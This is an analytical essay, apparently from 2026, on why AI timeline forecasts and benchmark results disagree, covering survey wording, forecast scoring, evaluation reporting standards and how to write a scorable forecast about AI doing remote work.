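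Whether the gap between scores on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing depends on how one measures it. Suppose that both scores follow the same S-shaped curve, with open-ended tasks one year behind. If the log-odds of success rise by three a year, the gap could be about 5 percentage points in the first year, 45 in the second and third, and 5 in the fourth. It would widen over the first two years and narrow over the last two, although the delay stayed at one year.

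A better test would be to measure the delay between when models first pass 50% on a checkable task and when they pass 50% on an open-ended task that takes people equally long. If the delay lengthens from one pair of tasks to the next, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that the chasm is growing. A delay that stayed at a year or shrank would count against them, as would a model that started to pass Epoch AI's employee standard soon after it saturated the checkable benchmarks.

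## Why forecasts of AI give different dates

Measuring the delay between two kinds of task requires specifying the tasks. Forecasts of when AI will match people are often less specific, so two forecasters whose dates are decades apart may be predicting different events.

### Every task and every occupation

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. They asked random groups of respondents when AI would outperform humans at everything, and they described that event in two ways:

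- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (1,714 answers).
- Full automation of labour: for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers (774 answers).

For both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

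| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

A headline writer could take 2027, 2047 or 2116 from this table and cite the same survey.

The 69-year gap makes little sense because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it much later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 paper on an earlier survey with 352 respondents, reports the same pattern, with an average forecast of 122 years for full automation.

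Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or answered about when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

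Disruption probably explains little of the gap, because respondents would have had to think it very likely for it to have so large an effect. It is more plausible that they mistakenly thought the question was about adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, when they write that the full automation date requires economic deployment. Since specialists misread the question, busy respondents could have misread it too.

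### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two forms. Half the respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance in 2040, after 17 years, while those who gave probabilities reached it in 2057, after 34 years. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two forms equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

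This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The shift was probably still real, because even the later of the two dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

Turning the answers into one date takes further choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Suppose one respondent gives a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while another gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2120. Averaging their probabilities puts the 50% date at 2040, while averaging their 50% dates puts it at 2075.

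Comparing surveys from different years is harder still, because they have defined "HLMI" differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined it as machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, and their respondents gave that an even chance by about 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined it as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and colleagues' definition covered every task. A trend line through the three surveys' dates would therefore mix changes in opinion with the effects of changing the definition.

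### The forecasts of 2026 side by side

Most forecasters now give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. In the table, "superforecasters" are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI": an agent can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
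| Legg | "Full AGI": AI covers the whole range of human thinking, including new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | AI has human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029, no probability given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
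| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | 50% by 2040 |
| Panel of AI experts | AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, the median year is 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, the median year is 2047 |
| Anthropic's staff | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of those who responded expect it by 2030 |
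| US adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives Legg's definitions, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) gives the higher figure. Kanchwala (2026) reports Hassabis's view in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Kokotajlo and Erdil spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel results, and Anthropic published its surveys in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*.

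Two forecasters can give different dates without disagreeing, because they may be forecasting different events. They do disagree if, for some year, one gives the harder event a higher probability of happening by then than the other gives the easier event.

Legg's forecast for minimal AGI and the panel's forecast of 2050 do not conflict. An agent could do what most people can do and still be worse than the best tenth of tax lawyers or radiologists. The panel's definition requires a system to beat those professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in their jobs, to be on sale, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

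The forecasts from Hassabis and the panel do conflict. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 must derive general relativity. Few professionals in the top tenth of their field could do that, yet Hassabis expects a system to pass before 2030, while the panel's experts put 2039 at the early end of their range. The conditions about cost and sale might explain a delay of a few years, but hardly ten.

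Hassabis and Legg both talk of AGI around 2028, but the AGI that Hassabis describes is closer to Legg's full version, which on Legg's account would arrive between about 2030 and 2034.

Anthropic's staff and the US public answered the same question and disagree. Neither group necessarily disagrees with the panel, because the question requires only one Nobel-level discovery, while the panel's definition requires reliable work in every office job. The 91% is a share of employees, not a probability, and it would be the same if each of those employees thought the discovery only slightly more likely than not.

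Erdil's date of 2040 probably conflicts with the panel's 2050, because "full automation" normally includes physical work and is therefore harder, but Patel's summary does not define the term. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put AGI three decades away. Erdil's opinion may have changed a lot since then, or "AGI" and "full automation" may mean different things.

The panel's headline date of 2050 is a median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The experts' 75% date, on the same assumption, is 2065, which implies a 60% chance by then. Interpolating between these puts the unconditional 50% date at about 2057, a rough estimate because it combines medians of different questions. The institute's post also contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes a system that beats the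 top human performance, not the 90th percentile, on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

A forecast of a score on a named benchmark is much less open to such confusion. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best result at the time was 6.9%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) gives the actual figure for June 2022 as 50.3%, close to the score they had predicted for three years later.

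On the log-odds scale, where equal steps mean equal progress along an S-shaped curve, the score had risen almost four times as far as the forecasters expected. But the contest tracked the best published score, which a single new model can raise sharply. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, in the last days of June 2022, when the best earlier published score was 6.9%. If Google had waited a week, the best score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast for 2022 would have been too high.

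The results for 2025 and 2026 mostly ran in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports how forecasts from its 2022 tournament did on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts from the institute's panel, of which Todd is a member.

| Forecast | Who made it | Forecast value | Outcome |
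|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | Reached in July 2025 |
| The same | Experts | 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

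Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical error was even larger. Todd gives two reasons for the errors. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasters chose values between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had read low scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when it is about as big as one from 10% to 20%.

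Researchers' forecasts were even further off for famous mathematical problems. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the date at about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was solved less than two years later.

Some forecasts were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they raised to about 75% in July. The estimate also depended on the statistic, since averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this transition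 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75% from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing and staff to slow, which would push the dates back unless AI's own research made up for it.

Even this scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right to expect little effect on national output and employment by now.

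These misses are good evidence that forecasters underrated progress on mathematics and programming. But nearly all of them came from misjudging one trend in reasoning models, so they aren't a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Someone who had judged that trend correctly would have done well on every question.

Asked in spring 2026 when a model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks, the panel's median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The starting point was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight takes 2.4 doublings, or until about the middle of 2027 if the horizon keeps doubling every six months. All three groups therefore expected a slowdown, though they answered before METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May.

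### Settling a forecast

It is harder to tell whether a forecast came true when the event is less exactly defined. Levy's bet was easy to settle because a chess match has a score, but Alexander declared victory in his bet on pictures nearly three years too early.

People can disagree about what a forecast means before anyone bets on it. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, readers debated the claim that AI had a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. One reader worked out that this claim, together with another about how fast companies would adopt AI, implied a 1-in-16 chance that AI would replace half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030. The reader would bet on that only if the terms defined "knowledge work" and counted new positions created before 2030. The second condition can determine who wins. If a country has 100 million such jobs, AI replaces people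 in 55 million of them, and people get 40 million new ones, AI has replaced 55% of the old positions but holds 39% of all positions.

Todd had put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%, and counts this forecast as a bad miss. The deadline is near, but the forecast was loosely worded, so whether he is right depends on what "solve" means.

| Possible wording | Answer |
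|---|---|
| An AI company announces a solution | Yes, in September 2026, when OpenAI announced one to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| A computer verifies a proof that AI helped to find | Yes, in November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis |
| AI finds the proof without guidance from a mathematician | The Riemann proof does not count, since Alpöge guided the approach |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize | Almost certainly no, because its rules require a wait of two years after publication |

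Forecasters commonly score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Todd's 7% scores 0.86 under either of the first two wordings, close to the worst possible, and 0.005 under the last, close to perfect. Todd's own reading is the sensible one for somebody who wants to know what AI can do, but a market whose rules mentioned the prize would still have to pay the people who bet on "no".

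Readers can also misinterpret the answers to a question with clear rules. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute's first report presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. The institute corrected the report after critics objected that the number was a predicted share of votes. A panellist who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario would have given the same answer, 30%, as one who was 51% sure.

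### Disagreement about mechanisms

Better definitions would not make everybody agree. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

In a small survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered the same precise question: how likely was it that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the median answers as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When told to suppose that AI already beat human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters put the likelihood at 18%, so most of them still doubted that the speed-up would follow.

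Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity", the idea that better AI could improve AI research enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of computers and data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

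A simple model shows why so much depends on this. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of AI research a company can run on the same chips. Suppose also that each doubling takes f times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone. Every doubling then takes f/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, takes:

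| Value of f | Change in time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% shorter each time | 27 months |
| 2.0 | No change | 5 years |
| 2.4 | 20% longer each time | 13 years |

Two people who agree on every definition and every benchmark score so far could still forecast dates a decade apart because one thinks the value is 1.6 and the other thinks it is 2.4. The model also leaves out Erdil's main doubt, which is whether the loop would run for that many doublings before it fizzled out.

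Whether the explosion happens by 2029 will be only weak evidence for either forecast. If it has not happened by then, the evidence will favour Erdil's 20% over a forecast of 50% by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to one. If it has, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to one. Neither ratio would change a firm opinion.

Surveys suggest that researchers' views on whether high-level machine intelligence would speed up technological progress change more slowly than their forecasts of when it will arrive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of its arrival. The median answer was 20% each time, while the forecast arrival date moved from 2061 to 2047.

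## Reporting rules that would make forecasts comparable

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how AI research works, and no reporting rule would change that. Most of the earlier disputes were simpler and arose because somebody quoted a number without the facts readers needed to interpret it. Whoever ran the test usually knew those facts.

### What a result has to state

| What to state | Reason | Earlier dispute it would have settled |
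|---|---|---|
| How the testers chose the tasks, and how many there were | A set picked for its failures has no meaningful success rate | Whether six published failures showed how GPT-3 usually performed |
| Attempts per task and the rule for counting them | Best-of-k can be several times all-of-k | Whether Codex could solve 29% or 70% of its problems |
| The test set-up | The software around a model can matter more than the model | Why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games |
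| Cost per task | Scores often rise with spending | Whether o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 described a product that anyone could afford |
| Who the human baseline was, and under what conditions | A percentile depends on the group | Whether GPT-4 was in the top 10% on the bar exam |
| Uncertainty | A few games or tasks leave a lot to luck | Whether a 3.5–2.5 win made Deep Blue stronger than Kasparov |
| Checks for contamination | A model may remember the answers | What the last gains on SWE-bench Verified meant |
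| Exact model version and test date | Companies reuse names | Much of the gap between 25% and 10% for o3 on FrontierMath |

Testers could also publish the number of successes on each task. Readers could then calculate the success rate, best-of-k, all-of-k and the share of tasks above any reliability threshold, which would end most arguments over which statistic to quote. For METR's suite, testers would publish 228 numbers between zero and six for each model. A company could publish these counts and still keep its tasks private.

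A forecast predicts a result, so it has to specify the same items in advance, along with a deadline, a probability and who will decide whether it came true.

### Proposals since 2024

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger pool. The standard error of a score s on n right-or-wrong questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the margin is ±3.5 percentage points.

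Miller, who works at Anthropic, also asks testers to account for related questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. When two models take the same test, Miller advises comparing them question by question. Suppose they score 80% and 83% on the same 500 tasks. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the gap has a margin of error of 4.8 points and is not statistically significant. If the models mostly fail the same tasks, and the analyst accounts for a correlation of 0.7 between their results, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points and the gap is significant. Miller found in 2024 that few developers reported error bars. Meta included them in its report on the Llama 3 models, but some were probably too narrow because Meta did not account for related questions.

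Error bars do not show how a score changes with the budget. METR's note on measures of ability therefore starts from two curves, one showing the system's score at each level of spending and the other a person's. It lists measures that can be read from these curves, including the score at a fixed budget, the budget needed for a fixed score, and the largest budget at which the system still does at least as well as a person given the same money. METR generally does not recommend one over the others. A single score is enough if the curve has flattened, but otherwise readers need several points. ARC Prize gave scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort, which comes close to such a curve.

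Even a well-chosen statistic is misleading if the test behind it is broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the faults reviewers found in the tasks, the unstated requirements the grading software enforces, how the testers checked for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that quote their own private benchmarks, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5.5. Developers do this only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic attach footnotes about memorised problems to some coding scores. But when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and later for its successor, it did not publish which tasks were broken, so outsiders cannot recalculate the old scores without them.

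Two checklists cover more of the process. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published one for agent benchmarks in 2025, after finding flaws such as that τ-bench could count an empty reply as a success. They ask builders to check that every task is solvable and that the grading accepts only correct work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the other in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), with advice from 23 experts. It covers tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Besides most of the items in the table above, they ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and to predict how models will perform in the near future, which outsiders could later score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied this checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each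 report included useful details that the others lacked, and all three were weak on sample questions and on how testers had tried to get the model's best performance.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the ranking of models usually carries over from one data set to another, while their scores do not. A forecast that one model will beat another is therefore more robust than a forecast that some model will reach 80%, which is only clear if the exact version of the test is specified. Rankings are less stable on the broad benchmarks now used for language models, which merge many tests into one number, because adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Hardt also suggests training every model on the same practice material before a test, to cancel out differences in what each has already seen.

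### Government guidance

Official guidance is mostly voluntary. The fullest is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The network asks testers to record the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, the uncertainty, the model version and the company that hosted the model, since two hosts may run the same model differently. It says testers should adjust their prompts on one part of a benchmark and take the final score from a separate part, typically 20–30% of the questions. It also calls it best practice to write a test plan before running the test.

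The guidance does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results, the two subjects behind most of the disputes since 2025. For agents, it refers readers to Zhu's checklist and a METR protocol, among others.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST described adoption as voluntary and asked for comments by 31 March. Princeton researchers replied with their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In February 2026, NIST published a second document on measuring uncertainty, with examples from 22 models on three benchmarks.

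*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST project from August that tests models on data their developers have never seen, starting with image analysis. Another NIST project from August, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations design their own tests. A custom test may suit a hospital or a bank better than a public benchmark, but its scores are harder to compare with anyone else's.

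### Who follows the rules

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. No benchmark had a link to a plan written in advance.

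Some of these gaps may exist because part of the data was copied automatically from leaderboards, which can lose details from the original reports. The copying is less likely to explain why only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs. Of 181 cases where several organisations had used the same measure, 94 showed a difference above the researchers' 5% threshold, although the researchers made no allowance for chance. A shared file format called Every Eval Ever, described in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, might help because it has a place for who ran a test, on which model and with what settings.

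### What trial registration did for medicine

McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine as a field that reporting rules improved. Drug companies could once run several trials and publish only those with favourable results, much as Meta could test 27 versions of a model and publish one rating. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless the organisers registered the trial and its main outcome before enrolling patients.

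In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published the best-known evidence that registration matters, a review of 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, about when registration began, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Better routine care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves a new treatment less room to help, but registration had also stopped researchers from picking an outcome afterwards.

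Rules worked less well when nobody enforced them. A US law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. Regulators had not fined anyone at that point. Another group found that only nine of 67 trials in five leading journals had reported their outcomes exactly as their registered plans specified. So even when a plan is registered, somebody has to check the report against it.

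AI developers publish on their own websites, so journal editors cannot enforce registration by rejecting unregistered results. Developers can also run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and register the test the next day as if they had not yet run it, whereas a drug company cannot secretly finish a five-year trial before registering it. Registration would therefore work best when an outsider holds the test questions. Setting pass marks early would still help, as MYCIN's developers advised. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting form for AI in high-stakes fields, reports that no pass marks were set before its own system was tested. That system would have missed a uniform pass mark of 0.80 on two measures.

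### A rule for existence claims

A claim that an AI system solved a problem once can be true whatever its success rate, so it needs a rule of its own. The announcement should state four things:

- Problems attempted: how many the developer tried, how many attempts it made and what it spent, including on failures. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten solved problems lacked the first number. Its October release included it, so readers could calculate the 9.3%.
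- Human contribution: who chose the problem, suggested the approach and picked out the promising answers. "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" leaves out Alpöge's guidance.
- Earlier literature: who looked for an existing solution, and where. A search of this kind would have stopped the claim about ten Erdős problems.
- Means of checking: who or what verified the answer. For a computer-checked proof, it should also say who compared the formal statement with the original problem.

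A complete announcement could be short. For instance, a company might write that its model disproved a conjecture on the ninth attempt, and that the company had spent $300,000 trying 60 open problems and solved two. It would add that a mathematician had chosen the problem but given no hints, that two specialists had found no earlier solution, and that an outside expert had checked the formal statement and Lean had accepted its proof.

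OpenAI went further with the unit distance conjecture by publishing the model's chance of solving the problem with different amounts of computing power, as METR notes. Those figures show whether the success was a fluke, but OpenAI chose the problem because the model had solved it, so they do not predict the model's chance of solving the next one.

People who publish a model's failures should likewise report how many prompts they tried, how many attempts the model had, and whether anyone had confirmed that the task was possible. That last check would have shown Apple's team that some of its river crossing puzzles were unsolvable.

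### Rewriting a forecast about remote work

Predictions like "AI will do most remote work by 2030" are common, but two reasonable people could disagree in 2031 about whether that one came true. Making it scorable takes eight decisions.

1. Ability or use. "Will do" could mean that AI systems are able to do the work or that employers have handed it over. The version below is about ability. A forecast of use would need its own wording, based on payrolls and contracts.

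2. Task set. The Remote Labor Index is an obvious choice but a poor one. If the log-odds of its best score kept rising as fast as they did between October 2025 and November 2026, the score would pass 50% about six weeks after the November result. A 2030 forecast needs work that nobody has collected yet, so it should specify a way of drawing projects instead of a list. A random draw of 400 remote projects that clients buy on named freelance websites in early 2031 would do, and models released earlier could not have trained on them. This covers freelance work only. Salaried jobs would need a second sample from employers, which would be much harder to get.

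3. Threshold. "Most" could refer to projects or to hours. Suppose that 80 projects take a person 5 hours each and 20 take 50 hours each, and that AI completes 60 of the short ones and two of the long ones. It has done 62% of the projects but only 29% of the hours. Hours are closer to what people mean by "most work".

4. Attempts and set-up. The system delivers one result per project. It may check and redo its own work, but no person may help it or choose among versions. Its makers must fix the software before the draw.

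5. Cost limit. The computing for a project, including anything the system throws away, may cost no more than the freelancer's fee.

6. Date. "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year. The system must be on public sale on 31 December 2030.

7. Judge. Three professionals in the field look at each piece of work without knowing who did it, and at least two must accept it. They also mark the freelancer's version, which supplies a human baseline. The forecast also has to name the organisation that runs the test and say what happens if it does not.

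8. Probability. The forecaster has to give a number.

With an invented probability, the result reads:

> There is a 70% chance that at least one AI system on public sale on 31 December 2030 can do more than half of remote freelance work, measured in hours. The test uses 400 projects drawn at random from those that clients buy on two named websites between January and March 2031 and that freelancers deliver entirely online. The system has one attempt at each, without human help, and may spend up to the freelancer's fee. A project counts as done if at least two of three professionals, who do not know who did the work, would accept it. A named organisation publishes the result by 30 September 2031. If it does not, the forecast is void.

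By the squared-distance rule, a forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while one who said 20% scores 0.64 or 0.04. The measured share determines whether the event happened, even if it is 50.5%. With 400 equally long projects, the margin of error would be about five points, and unequal lengths make it wider, so a close result would be partly luck. Forecasters can reduce the role of luck by giving separate probabilities for 25%, 50% and 75% of the hours.

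### Objections

At the Remote Labor Index's average price of about $600 a project, the spending limit allows up to $240,000 for each system, not counting reviewers' pay. Testers can save money by buying more tasks instead of more attempts. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across questions from zero to one, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance of the average by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it for the same cost. Repeated attempts are worth the money when the claim is about reliability. Testers can also skip some tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores that others have reported, and its margins of error narrow as more scores come in. These predictions are good enough for a rough comparison, but somebody should still run the test to settle a forecast, because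 a method that relies on past patterns will do worst on a model that departs from them.

Companies will also train towards any measure that brings publicity. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to build meaningful benchmarks. A fresh random draw limits the damage, because a company that trains its model on freelance work in general improves the ability being forecast. Some researchers have instead built tests that keep adding examples current models get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that Hardt's group proved progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds. A random draw avoids this problem because it does not depend on which examples models get wrong.

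A benchmark may stop being informative before the forecast falls due. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and called one saturated when its top models were too close to tell apart. They took the gap between the first and fifth models, divided it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and calculated

saturation = e^(−R²)

A value near 1 means that the gap cannot be distinguished from noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, including about 43% of those less than two years old, so few forecasts for 2030 should rely on a benchmark that exists today.

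The classification of individual benchmarks is less certain. Akhtar and colleagues calculated saturation using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. Its saturation is 0.95 using the square root, which they class as very high, but 0.29 using the full 500, which they class as low. The choice affects the ranking of benchmarks much less than their classification.

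A study of 60 benchmarks found that larger tests were less saturated, partly because its formula gives larger tests a smaller standard error. It found no sign that keeping the questions secret helps, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule it out. Its advice to decide in advance when to retire a benchmark also applies to forecasters. They should name a successor to any fixed test they use, or state that the forecast becomes void if the testers withdraw the test.

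Commercial incentives are the hardest problem, because a company gains from quoting its best number and loses nothing by leaving out the rest. Openness is not clearly growing, either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, and the number that prepared reports for it fell from nine to seven. Since companies control their own launch pages, the pressure has to come from organisations they need. Benchmark owners can refuse to list incomplete results, and ARC Prize already lists scores from different set-ups separately. Forecasting websites can refuse to settle a question on a number without a stated set-up, and large customers can ask for the settings before they sign a contract.

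A single standard would also hide rare but important abilities if it required only one number. A model that completes one dangerous task out of 500, and only once in six attempts, has an average success rate of 0.03%, which most tables would round to zero. The count for that task would still show the success. McCaslin and colleagues ask for representative figures such as the mean and the maximum, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests worst-case statistics for judging risk. Testers should follow up a single success with hundreds more attempts at the same task, because one success in six is consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 64%.
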